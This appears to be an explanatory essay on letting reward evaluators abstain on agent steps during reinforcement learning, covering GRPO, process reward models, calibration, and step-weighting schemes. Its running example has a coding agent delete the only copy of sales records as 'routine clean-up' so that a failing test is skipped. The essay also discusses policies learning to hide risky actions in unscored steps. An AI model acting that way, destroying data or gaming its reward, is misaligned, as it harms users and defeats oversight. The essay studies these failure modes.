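# Letting an evaluator abstain on steps it cannot judge

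## What does it mean for an evaluator to abstain on a step?

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, an *evaluator* scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. When its work is long, as when a coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a program over dozens of turns, developers may want to score individual *steps*, such as a line of reasoning or a tool call, as well as the end result.

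An evaluator that must score every step will sometimes guess on the hard ones, and the policy then learns from those guesses. One remedy is to let the evaluator *abstain*, which means giving the step no score. Another is to give each step a *relevance weight*, which sets how much its score counts toward the total reward. An *unscored step* is one on which the evaluator abstains or whose weight is zero. A policy might learn to take its riskiest actions on unscored steps.

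### Outcome rewards and step rewards

An *outcome reward* gives one number to a whole attempt, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining outcome and step feedback, describes such rewards as reliable and hard to game when the checker is trustworthy, but notes that they don't show which steps helped. This is a problem in long agent tasks, because a single number rewards or punishes every step in a run alike. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) points out that successful runs contain redundant or lucky steps and that failed runs consist mostly of correct ones.

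A *process reward model* is a language model that developers train on labelled steps so that it can score each step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the usual labels as −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct, with one label at the end of each step. The alternative is a *judge*, a language model prompted with what to look for, often as a list of criteria called a rubric. Both are cheaper than human labellers, and both make mistakes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the scores of learned reward models and judges as proxies for the intended objective.

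### How scores become updates

A widely used algorithm for turning scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one prompt the policy writes a group of n responses, and the evaluator gives them rewards r₁ to rₙ. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

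Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

The result, Aᵢ, is the *advantage* of response i, which sets the direction and size of the update. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful response has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. The update makes every token (word or piece of a word) of the successful response more likely and every token of the other three less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation because, as Lambert explains, it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail.

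In this plain version, all tokens of a response share one advantage, so training reinforces or discourages the whole response together, including any step that no evaluator looked at. *DeepSeekMath* also has a version in which a process reward model scores every step. The algorithm normalises each score by the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. Suppose the fourth of five steps has no score and the fifth has a normalised score of +0.5. The tokens of the fourth step then receive an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces a step that the evaluator did not judge.

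An unscored step still takes part in training unless it is masked. *Masking* sets the advantage of a step or response to zero so that it adds nothing to the update. Another option is to give every unscored step a *default value* as its reward, but the choice of value affects training. If most steps earn 1, a default of 0 is below the group's mean and acts as a penalty, while a default of 1 acts as a small bonus.

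### Three reasons for leaving a step unscored

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a reporting script that fails one of its tests. The agent takes five steps, and three evaluators review the run. The verdicts and weights in this example are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | Judge with a confidence threshold | Judge with a rubric on bug fixing | Relevance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
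| 1 | Reads the error log and finds the failing function | good | pass | 0.25 |
| 2 | Looks up every place that calls the function | good | pass | 0.20 |
| 3 | Rewrites the function | good | pass | 0.35 |
| 4 | Deletes a directory, with the note "routine clean-up of temporary files" | no score | not applicable | 0 |
| 5 | Runs the tests and reports that they pass | good | pass | 0.20 |

The directory in step 4 holds the only copy of last year's sales records. (TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a similar accident, in which the coding agent Claude Code allegedly destroyed a developer's work.) All three evaluators leave the deletion unscored, but no single fix would work for all three.

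The judge with a confidence threshold is *uncertain*, because it cannot tell from the command and the note what the directory contained. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a judge of this type for comparing pairs of responses. When its estimated confidence falls below a threshold, it returns no verdict and a stronger model takes over. That would also be a sensible response to step 4, since a listing of the directory or a better judge might settle the matter.

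Evaluators are less certain about some kinds of step than others. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on training models to search for information before answering, compares a language model's step labels with the research team's on 50 runs. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage of thought added useful information. Kappa can be low just because nearly all steps have the same label, so 0.12 doesn't necessarily mean that most of the labels were wrong. Still, an evaluator that abstains when in doubt would probably abstain far more often on reasoning steps than on answer steps.

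With the bug-fixing rubric, *no criterion applies* to a deletion. The criteria cover whether the agent located the fault, changed the right lines and ran the tests. The judge can return "not applicable" with complete confidence, and a stronger judge would return the same, because the rubric has no criterion about destroying data. Gandhi and colleagues let their judge answer pass, fail or not applicable on each criterion for a whole run. In their example, a criterion about pagination (fetching a long list page by page) does not apply to a run that never fetched a list.

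In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models to answer medical questions. They decide at each step which rubric criteria apply, mostly by rule. For example, their judge checks how the policy appraised its evidence only on steps that follow a search with results. While drafting the rubric, they also had a language model rewrite any criterion that came out as non-applicable more than 80% of the time, reasoning that such criteria usually have conditions that are too narrow or ambiguous. A "not applicable" can therefore result from a poorly written criterion as well as from one that doesn't fit the step.

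The relevance weight expresses a judgment that the step is *unimportant*. Tidying up contributed nothing to repairing the script, so it gets a weight of zero. This evaluator may have marked the deletion as bad, but multiplying that mark by zero keeps it from affecting the policy. A stronger judge or a longer rubric would not help, because the weight measures contribution to the task, not possible harm.

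These reasons are easy to confuse, and an early and influential dataset used one label for both ambiguous steps and steps that make no progress. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. In the main text, neutral indicates ambiguity, which let the researchers put off deciding how to treat such steps. In the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress towards the solution.

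Whether Lightman and colleagues counted neutral as positive or negative made little difference to their results. When their process reward model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral counted as negative. They also trained no policy against these scores, so no policy could adapt to the neutral label. They stopped labelling each solution at its first mistake, which left every later step without a label for reasons of cost and fair comparison. A later scheme, *VersaPRM* (2025), reserves its middle label, "OK", for correct steps that add little, and counts any step that takes great effort to verify as bad. This leaves little room for abstaining out of uncertainty and penalizes sound steps that are laborious to check.

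### The policy's own "I don't know"

In this literature, "abstention" can also mean that a policy declines to answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies, among other settings, training in which the policy receives a fixed reward for "I don't know" and a different reward for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. It examines when training makes the policy give up on problems it could have attempted. The evaluator in that setting does not abstain, since it assigns a reward to every response.

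*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) illustrates the difference between a policy abstaining and an evaluator abstaining. Its process reward model scores each step of a policy's reasoning about an image on whether the description is accurate and whether the confidence that follows fits the description. Training on these scores makes the policy decline more often when an image is too ambiguous for safe advice, but the evaluator itself does not abstain. The problem of unscored steps arises only when the evaluator abstains.

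### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers describe classifiers that can answer "don't know" by two numbers, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines formally. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which the classifier gives a verdict, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. For an evaluator that can abstain on steps, each step is a case and each score is a verdict.

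An evaluator that has to score all 100 steps in a set might get 14 wrong. If it can abstain on the 20 it finds hardest, it might get only 4 of the remaining 80 wrong. Coverage would then drop from 100% to 80%, and risk from 14% to 5%. Real classifiers can make similar trade-offs. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network that labelled about 93.5% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and set its threshold to guarantee, with high probability, an error rate of at most 1% on the images it accepted. It accepted 78.6% of the test images and mislabelled 0.92% of those.

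Coverage and selective risk leave out much that matters for safety. Both treat a missed typo and a missed deletion as equally serious. If 5 of the 100 steps are dangerous and all 5 are among the 20 unscored ones, coverage is still 80% and selective risk is still 5%. The definitions also assume a fixed distribution of cases. This is reasonable for photographs, which don't change when a classifier declines to label some of them. But each training update changes the mix of steps a policy produces, so figures from before training may not describe the steps it produces by the end.

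### Reward hacking and the central question

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. The formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the same under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

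J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the measured reward and J₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ increases the measured reward but decreases the true one.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic (measured reward 1, true reward 1) scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms (measured 0, true 2). A reward that counts both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no plan can score higher than another on it while being worse overall. So leaving things out of a reward is roughly safe as long as the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing the reward includes.

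A dangerous unscored step breaks that condition. In the file-deletion example, suppose each good step is worth 1, losing the records is worth −5, and the evaluator gives no reward for step 4. Suppose also that the failing test reads those records and is skipped once they are gone. The run with the deletion then has a measured reward of 4 but a true value of −1. A run that leaves the directory alone, and whose last step fails because the test still fails, has a measured reward and a true value of 3. If GRPO compares these two runs, it reinforces the one with the deletion.

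But the definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, not that training will lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Nearly every practical reward is hackable in this sense, so the label by itself predicts little about a given training run.

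The central empirical question is whether a policy learns to put risky behaviour in steps that escape scoring. This learned shift is called *routing* here, and it requires that training itself moves behaviour into the unscored steps. Finding risky steps among the unscored ones doesn't establish routing, because risky steps may be hard to judge from the start and an evaluator may skip them even before training. To tell whether the behaviour that moved is risky, researchers need a *gold check*, a more trustworthy evaluation that they keep hidden from training and apply to both scored and unscored steps.

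## Do judges know which steps they cannot judge?

Letting an evaluator abstain can help because a wrong score can do more damage than a missing one. Whether it helps depends on how much damage each does and on whether the evaluator is uncertain about the steps it would score wrongly.

### When abstaining is the cheaper option

*Chow's rule* is the standard way to weigh the penalty for abstaining against the risk of a wrong verdict. It is named after C. K. Chow, who published on character recognition in 1957 and on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right one and c for abstaining. If the evaluator's best guess has a probability p of being wrong, giving that verdict has an expected penalty of p, so the evaluator should abstain when p exceeds c. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025)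 states the rule for losses in general, with the evaluator abstaining when the expected loss of its prediction reaches the penalty for abstaining.

With two possible verdicts and c = 0.2, the evaluator passes a step that is more than 80% likely to be good, fails a step that is less than 20% likely to be good, and abstains in between. It doesn't need exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold. If c is 0.5 or more, abstaining is never better than giving the more likely verdict, which is wrong at most half the time.

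The earlier example of 100 steps shows the rule's tradeoff between coverage and selective risk. Suppose the evaluator errs on 2% of the 50 clearest steps, 10% of the next 30 and 50% of the remaining 20.

| Steps scored | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Selective risk | Total cost if abstaining costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 14 | 14% | 14 |
| The 80 clearest | 80% | 4 | 5% | 8 |
| The 50 clearest | 50% | 1 | 2% | 11 |

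At c = 0.2, Chow's rule abstains on the 20 coin-flip steps and scores the rest, which gives the lowest total penalty of the three options. At c = 0.05, it would also abstain on the middle 30. But abstaining lowers selective risk only if the evaluator can tell the groups apart. If it abstained on 20 steps at random, coverage would still drop to 80%, but selective risk would stay at about 14%.

A low error rate alone does not show that a model abstains well. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison requires both models to have the same coverage, meaning the share of questions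 they answer.

Wrongly passing an agent step and wrongly failing one are rarely equally serious errors. Suppose the penalty is 20 for passing a harmful step, 1 for failing a harmless one and 0.2 for abstaining. If a file deletion has a 10% chance of being harmful, the expected penalty is 2 for passing it and 0.9 for failing it, so the evaluator should abstain. With these penalties, it should abstain on every step whose chance of harm is between 1% and 80%. A larger penalty for passing harmful steps would lower the 1% bound, so the evaluator would abstain on more steps.

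That calculation takes c as given, but c depends on what happens to the step afterwards. I think this is the weakest part of the argument for abstention in training.

If a person or a stronger model reviews the step, c is the cost of the review. If the step instead receives the same reward as a passed step, abstaining has the same effect on the policy as passing it. The loss for the deletion is then 2 whether the judge abstains or passes it, and failing it would have given the lowest loss.

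Chow's rule also requires knowing p. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule for a policy that can give up partway through an answer. The policy stops when the expected reward of continuing falls below a fixed reward for stopping. Their proofs assume that this expected reward is known exactly, but in their experiments a small network estimates it from the model's internal states well enough to be useful. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3's answers were correct 16% of the time when it completed every attempt and 64% of the time when it gave up on 90% of them. Here the policy is abstaining on its own answers, but an evaluator needs the same kind of estimate about its verdicts.

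### A judge with a calibrated threshold

A judge's own report of its confidence is a poor estimate of p. Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo choose the better of two responses on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat assistants. It agreed with human choices on 72% of pairs, but its stated confidence was off by 22 percentage points on average. The stated confidence also barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.55, where guessing would give 0.5. The probability that the model assigned to its chosen label did somewhat better, at 0.64.

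Jung and colleagues replace these signals with *simulated annotators*. They show the judge a few example verdicts from one human annotator and ask for its verdict on the new pair, then repeat this with examples from other annotators, typically for five runs. The confidence is the favoured response's average probability across the runs. If the five runs give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the judge picks A with confidence 0.7. On AlpacaEval, this method cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from about 22 points to 9.5 and raised the AUROC to 0.72.

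Most of that gain may have little to do with imitating people. When the researchers assigned the example verdicts at random, the calibration error still fell to 11 points and the AUROC rose to 0.71. Asking several times with varied prompts seems to account for much of the gain.

The next step is to choose a threshold using human labels. The user sets α, the tolerated rate of disagreement with humans, and δ, the tolerated chance of exceeding that rate. The procedure starts with a very high threshold, counts disagreements among the labelled pairs above it, and computes an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold and repeats, stopping before the bound exceeds α. For example, if the judge disagrees with humans on 10 of 200 pairs, the observed rate is 5% and the bound at δ = 0.1 is about 7.6%, so with α at 10% the threshold can go lower.

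If a judge's confidence on a pair is below its threshold, the pair passes to a stronger judge. The researchers calibrate the stronger judge's threshold on the pairs where the weaker judges abstained. The main experiments use Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also below its threshold, the pair gets no verdict.

Jung and colleagues repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. With δ = 0.1, at least about 90% of the splits should meet the target. The last column shows the results when they used GPT-4-turbo alone and took its confidence at face value.

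| Dataset | Target agreement with humans | Coverage | Splits that met the target | Splits that met it with uncalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 42.0% |
| ChatArena (real user conversations) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 0.1% |
| Auto-J (a benchmark for judges) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 2.4% |

The guarantee held, but the judges left between 37% and 57% of the pairs without a verdict. Better confidence estimates would reduce that share. The guarantee works with almost any confidence measure, because a poor one forces the threshold up until the judges decide few cases.

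To see which pairs the judges declined, the researchers also collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 ChatArena pairs. The share of annotators who sided with the majority was 0.902 for pairs that the judges scored and 0.815 for pairs on which they abstained, so abstention tracked human disagreement, but loosely. Coin flips by three to five annotators would produce a share of around 0.7, so people still agreed fairly often on the pairs that the judges declined. The two groups of pairs did not differ significantly in the word overlap or length difference between responses, so the judges do not seem to have relied on those shortcuts.

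The judges in these results compared pairs of whole responses, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges may be better at identifying what they cannot judge. But even with better models, the guarantee, like selective risk, only covers verdicts on average, so a judge could meet it while misjudging every destructive command, if such commands are rare.

### How far step scores overestimate success

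For individual steps, the best evidence concerns process reward models. Developers often interpret such a model's score for a step as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer if the model writing it continues from there. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had six language models write solutions to mathematics problems, cut each solution off after every step, and had the same model continue many times from each cut. They then compared the process reward model's score at each step with the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

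The scores were too high, particularly for weak policies and hard problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open process reward model, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on the MATH500 problem set, depending on the policy, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. In the worst case, the policy solved only 14% of the problems on a single attempt, and overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error.

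Such scores can mislead people into giving a policy too few attempts at a problem. Park and colleagues used them to decide how many solutions, up to 64, a policy should write for each problem to have a 99% chance of at least one success. The original scores were so optimistic that the policies wrote only about one solution per problem. The smallest policy, Llama-3.2-1B, then solved 23% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 48% when it made all 64 attempts. With recalibrated scores, it solved 46% and used 64% of the full budget of attempts.

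Park and colleagues recalibrate the model by retraining it on measured success rates from 500 problems to predict several quantiles of the success rate instead of one number. The true success rate should exceed the 10% quantile nine times out of ten. The expected calibration error fell to between 0.004 and 0.10 on AIME and to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500.

Those averages make the result look better than it is, because weak policies fail nearly every AIME problem and a model that predicts failure almost everywhere has a low average error. Another error measure, which weights each band of confidence equally, was still between 0.13 and 0.40 on AIME after recalibration, and it got slightly worse for two of the six policies on MATH500. The scores that matter most for abstention may therefore still be unreliable, because high scores on hard problems are rare.

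A calibrated score also doesn't show how uncertain the evaluator is. A score of 0.5 can mean a confident forecast that the policy will succeed half the time, or that the evaluator has no basis for predicting the outcome. The distance between the quantiles is a better guide to when to abstain. A range from 0.45 to 0.55 reflects a confident forecast, while a range from 0.05 to 0.95 would be a reason to abstain.

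Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, trace the errors to two sources. Let r be the score of a step, q₁ the true success rate of the policy that produced the training labels, and q₂ the true success rate of the policy now under evaluation. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first bracket is uncertainty about the evaluator, which may have had too little data or learned it badly. The second is uncertainty about the policy. Suppose the score is 0.8, the labelling policy succeeds 70% of the time, and the current policy succeeds 40% of the time. The total error is then 0.4, of which 0.1 comes from the evaluator and 0.3 would remain even if the evaluator had learned its labels perfectly.

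Qiao and colleagues observed both effects on problems that combine text and images. When they kept the policy the same, errors centred on zero for familiar problems but were much larger for geometry problems held out of training. When they switched to a weaker policy, the scores became too high even on familiar problems.

BayesianPRM gives the evaluator several scoring heads. A small network learns how much weight to give each head on a given step, based on how well the heads explain held-out labels. A second adjustment shifts weight towards the heads that give the lowest scores, to counter overestimation. Averaged over four benchmarks, the expected calibration error fell from 0.257 to 0.186. Choosing the best of 16 answers with the new scores gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for a standard process reward model.

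Qiao and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, and their equation suggests a problem with doing so. All heads learn from the same policy's labels, so disagreement among them can reveal uncertainty about the evaluator but not a change in the policy. The second adjustment assumes the new policy is weaker. But a policy usually gets stronger during training, which makes q₁ − q₂ negative, so lowering the scores makes that part of the error worse.

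### The "Unknown" option

Developers can also tell a judge that it may decline. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, recommends giving a language-model grader "a way out", such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. This is meant to stop the grader from making things up. The guide also recommends checking graders closely against human experts and using a separate judge for each dimension of a rubric.

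This advice is sensible when the evidence is plainly missing, as when a judge sees a deletion command but no listing of the directory. It may not be enough when the judge has the evidence but misreads it. The "Unknown" option depends on the judge detecting its own uncertainty, and GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence was nearly useless for finding its errors. Anthropic gives no figures on how often graders use the option correctly.

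The guide is also about evaluation, where a person can look into an "Unknown" in a report. In training, an "Unknown" leaves a step without a score.

### Why training undermines the guarantee

Jung and colleagues' guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. They tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on responses from one set of chat models and testing on responses from another. With a target of 85% agreement on ChatArena, 91.0% of splits still met the target, but coverage fell to 55.4%. The guarantee also held at a 90% target, with 31.8% coverage.

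This is encouraging for judging a new model, but those models had not adapted to the judge. A policy in training does adapt, because each update makes high-scoring steps more common, including those that scored well by mistake. Suppose an evaluator always passes bad steps that contain a reassuring comment, and these steps account for one percentage point of its 5% selective risk. If training raises their share from 1% to 30% of scored steps, selective risk rises to about 33%. The evaluator and its threshold haven't changed, and its confidence on those steps is still high, so it doesn't abstain on them.

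Recalibration can repair some of this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training language models for accuracy on factual questions often weakened the models' own confidence signals, and that refitting a separate confidence estimator afterwards largely restored the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their estimator predicted errors in a model's own answers, not in a judge's verdicts. The equivalent for an evaluator would be to collect new trusted labels on the current policy's steps periodically during training, which would also make it possible to track coverage.

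### Guarantees against adversarial inputs

The theoretical paper *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. It lets an adversary with full knowledge of the classifier choose the test inputs. Without abstention, no useful guarantee is possible, because the adversary can find one input that the classifier gets wrong and repeat it.

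The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier on labelled examples. It then searches for an alternative classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many inputs in the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. Where the two disagree, the training data are not enough to determine which is right, so Rejectron abstains. It repeats the search until no alternative disagrees on more than a small share of the remaining inputs.

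With high probability, this keeps small both the share of test inputs that Rejectron mislabels and the share of ordinary inputs on which it abstains. The upper bounds on both shares shrink roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and also the number of test inputs. The flexibility of the set of candidate classifiers is measured by d, the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, each bound is about 6%.

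Goldwasser and colleagues explain that there can't be a comparable limit on abstentions for the adversary's inputs, because if the test inputs look nothing like the training inputs, the right response may be to reject nearly all of them. They bound the abstention rate on test inputs only by the rate on ordinary inputs plus the statistical distance between the training and test distributions. When the distributions don't overlap, that distance is 1, so the bound allows abstaining on every input. If training moves a policy's steps far from the calibration data, a sound evaluator might therefore abstain on almost all of them.

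The result also requires a batch of test inputs in advance and a correct labelling rule that stays the same and belongs to a known set of limited flexibility. If even the best available classifier is wrong 1% of the time, errors and needless abstentions together can be on the order of 10%.

In training, steps arrive one after another. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study this setting in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In each round, the learner sees either an ordinary input or one injected by an adversary, without knowing which, and either predicts its label or abstains. It is penalized for every wrong prediction and for abstaining on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on an injected one. After each round it learns the true label, which always follows one fixed rule.

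How well the learner can do depends on whether it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that knows this distribution. It abstains when both possible labels would leave a lot of uncertainty about the rule, and otherwise predicts, so each mistake removes a fixed fraction of the uncertainty. For d = 1 and a million rounds, it makes at most 48 mistakes, however many inputs the adversary injects, and on average at most two needless abstentions.

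A learner does worse when it doesn't know the distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) showed that it can still keep mistakes and needless abstentions to a vanishing share of rounds for any set of rules with finite VC dimension d, if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off for this case, which is about T^α mistakes and about d·T^(1−α) needless abstentions over T rounds, for any α from 0 up to 1. With d = 1, a million rounds and constants left out, α = 1/2 gives about 1,000 of each, while α = 1/4 gives about 32 mistakes and 32,000 needless abstentions.

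An adversary that reacts to the learner's past decisions is a better model of a policy in training. Against this kind of adversary, the guarantees of Blanchard and colleagues cover only sets of rules with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. Their results also extend to a learner that never finds out the true label after abstaining, like an evaluator whose unscored steps nobody reviews. But that learner still finds out whether each of its predictions was right, and nobody gives a judge this feedback in ordinary training on its scores.

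The largest gap between this theory and training is in the consequences of abstaining. Goel and colleagues motivate abstention without penalty with a doctor who declines to diagnose unfamiliar symptoms and a self-driving car that hands control to the driver. In both cases someone else takes over. But when an evaluator abstains on an agent's step, the agent has already taken the step and may still be rewarded for it.

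## How do training systems skip steps or weigh them by relevance?

When an evaluator leaves a step unscored, the effect on training depends on how the system combines the scores it does have. A common choice is a weighted mean: multiply each step's score by its relevance weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the weights. For scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ,

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

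Suppose a run has four steps, scored 1, 1, 1 and 0. With equal weights, R is 0.75. If the bad step's weight is cut to 0.1 while the others stay at 1, R is 3/3.1, or about 0.97. If that weight is cut to zero, R is 1. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, dropping a step has the same effect as giving it the average score of the others.

A minimum rule takes the lowest step score as the total, so the run gets 0 however small the bad step's weight is. But if the evaluator abstains on that step, the lowest remaining score is 1.

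### Why weights need not be equal

Equal weights can hide a dangerous step too. If an agent takes 99 routine steps that each score 1 and one destructive step that scores 0, the plain mean is 0.99. Giving the destructive step a weight of 50 lowers the mean to 0.66. Weighting can therefore make safety-critical steps count for more, provided the evaluator recognises them.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses weights in this way to train a safety monitor. Before each action that an agent proposes, the monitor chooses to continue, ask for clarification or stop. The monitor is the policy, and each of its decisions is a step. A single reward for the whole run would penalise every decision for a later miss, including correct decisions to continue before any sign of risk. Scoring each decision separately avoids this, but most decisions are routine, so without weights they would dominate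 the update.

The remedy is to give equal total weight to the steps where the monitor should continue and the steps where it should intervene. In a run with 95 routine steps and 5 that call for intervention, weighting every step equally would give the five only 5% of the total. Balancing the classes gives them 50%, so each counts 19 times as much as a routine step. The resulting monitor scored 53.0 on Youden's J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points), averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 46.2 for the best other open-source monitor. The training method has several other new parts, so this comparison doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

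A language model labelled the recorded runs before training, so the monitor can't change a step's class by how it writes its verdict. It can still affect which steps it faces, because asking or stopping ends the run. But stopping before any sign of risk earns the lowest score, which discourages the monitor from stopping early to avoid difficult steps.

### Rules that decide which criteria apply

FaithMed, the medical training method of Zhang and colleagues, has no single weight per step, only rules about which criteria apply. Its 15 criteria fall into five groups:

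- **Ask** (is the clinical question clear?) applies to the opening step.
- **Acquire** (is the search well aimed?) applies to every search.
- **Appraise** and **Apply** (does the policy assess the evidence and relate it to the patient?) apply to any step that follows a search with results.
- **Assess** (does the policy review its conclusion?) applies to the final answer.

A judge marks each applicable criterion m as met (Jₘ = 1) or not (Jₘ = 0). The system then subtracts μₘ, the average mark on that criterion among comparable steps to which it applies, and adds up the differences:

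r = Σₘ (Jₘ − μₘ).

Zhang and colleagues score a step on each criterion by subtracting the average for comparable steps. If 80% of those steps meet a criterion, meeting it adds 0.2 and failing it subtracts 0.8. A criterion that does not apply adds nothing, which is also what an average step would earn on it. They subtract the average so that the policy does not learn to favour runs that merely satisfy easy or frequently applicable criteria. The paper describes summing these differences in one place and taking their mean in another.

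Finally, the system normalises r among comparable steps to get a process advantage, multiplies it by 0.05, and adds it to the advantage from the correctness of the final answer. Average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks rose from 41.0% with outcome rewards alone to 47.8% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 56.5% to 61.2% for one with 4 billion. When the researchers instead gave each whole run one process reward, accuracy was only 41.5% for the smaller model and 56.8% for the larger one. They attribute this to early searches receiving credit or blame for criteria that only later steps can affect.

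The policy can influence which criteria apply through its actions, but not through its wording. If it answers without searching, it avoids the criteria on searching and using evidence. If a search returned nothing, the Appraise and Apply criteria would also not apply to the next step. The outcome reward makes these shortcuts less rewarding when the evidence helps the policy answer correctly.

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues gives some indication of what happens to behaviour that the reward leaves out. They removed one group of criteria at a time and retrained the smaller model. Its score on the missing group was 3 to 9 points lower than with the full reward, but no lower than before training. On Acquire, for example, the model scored 27.1 before training, 50.1 after training with the full reward, and 41.8 after training without the Acquire criteria. These criteria measure the quality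 of reasoning, though, and reasoning badly would raise a policy's reward less than a risky shortcut might.

### Judges that decide which steps get the credit

Gandhi and colleagues designed DRACO for tasks where no program can check the outcome. A judge scores the whole run on a rubric, and GRPO turns the score into an advantage for the run. The judge also cites the steps responsible for each verdict, and DRACO uses these citations to divide the advantage among the steps instead of giving every step the same advantage.

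If p passed criteria and f failed criteria cite a step, its quality is Q = p/(p + f). The step's weight w depends on whether the run did better or worse than its group:

w = Q if A ≥ 0, and w = 1 − Q if A < 0.

Each step receives a share of the run's total credit or blame equal to its weight divided by the sum of all weights. In symbols, every token of step j gets the advantage

aⱼ = A · N · wⱼ / (nⱼ · Σₖ wₖ),

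where nⱼ is the number of tokens in the step and N is the number in all steps together. Dividing by nⱼ prevents a step from gaining influence by being long.

If four steps have qualities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each good step gets a third of the credit in a better-than-average run, and the bad step gets none. In a worse-than-average run, the bad step gets all the blame. This division is sensible, but a step that fails every criterion in an otherwise successful run gets an advantage of zero, which effectively masks it instead of penalizing it.

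A step that no criterion cites receives even more credit, because DRACO gives it the average quality of the cited steps. If the bad step in the example had no citation, its quality would be 1 and it would receive a quarter of the credit. Gandhi and colleagues trace a real seven-step run in which the only uncited step received 14% of the credit, more than four of the six cited steps did. The deletion in the bug-fixing example could also go uncited and receive credit this way.

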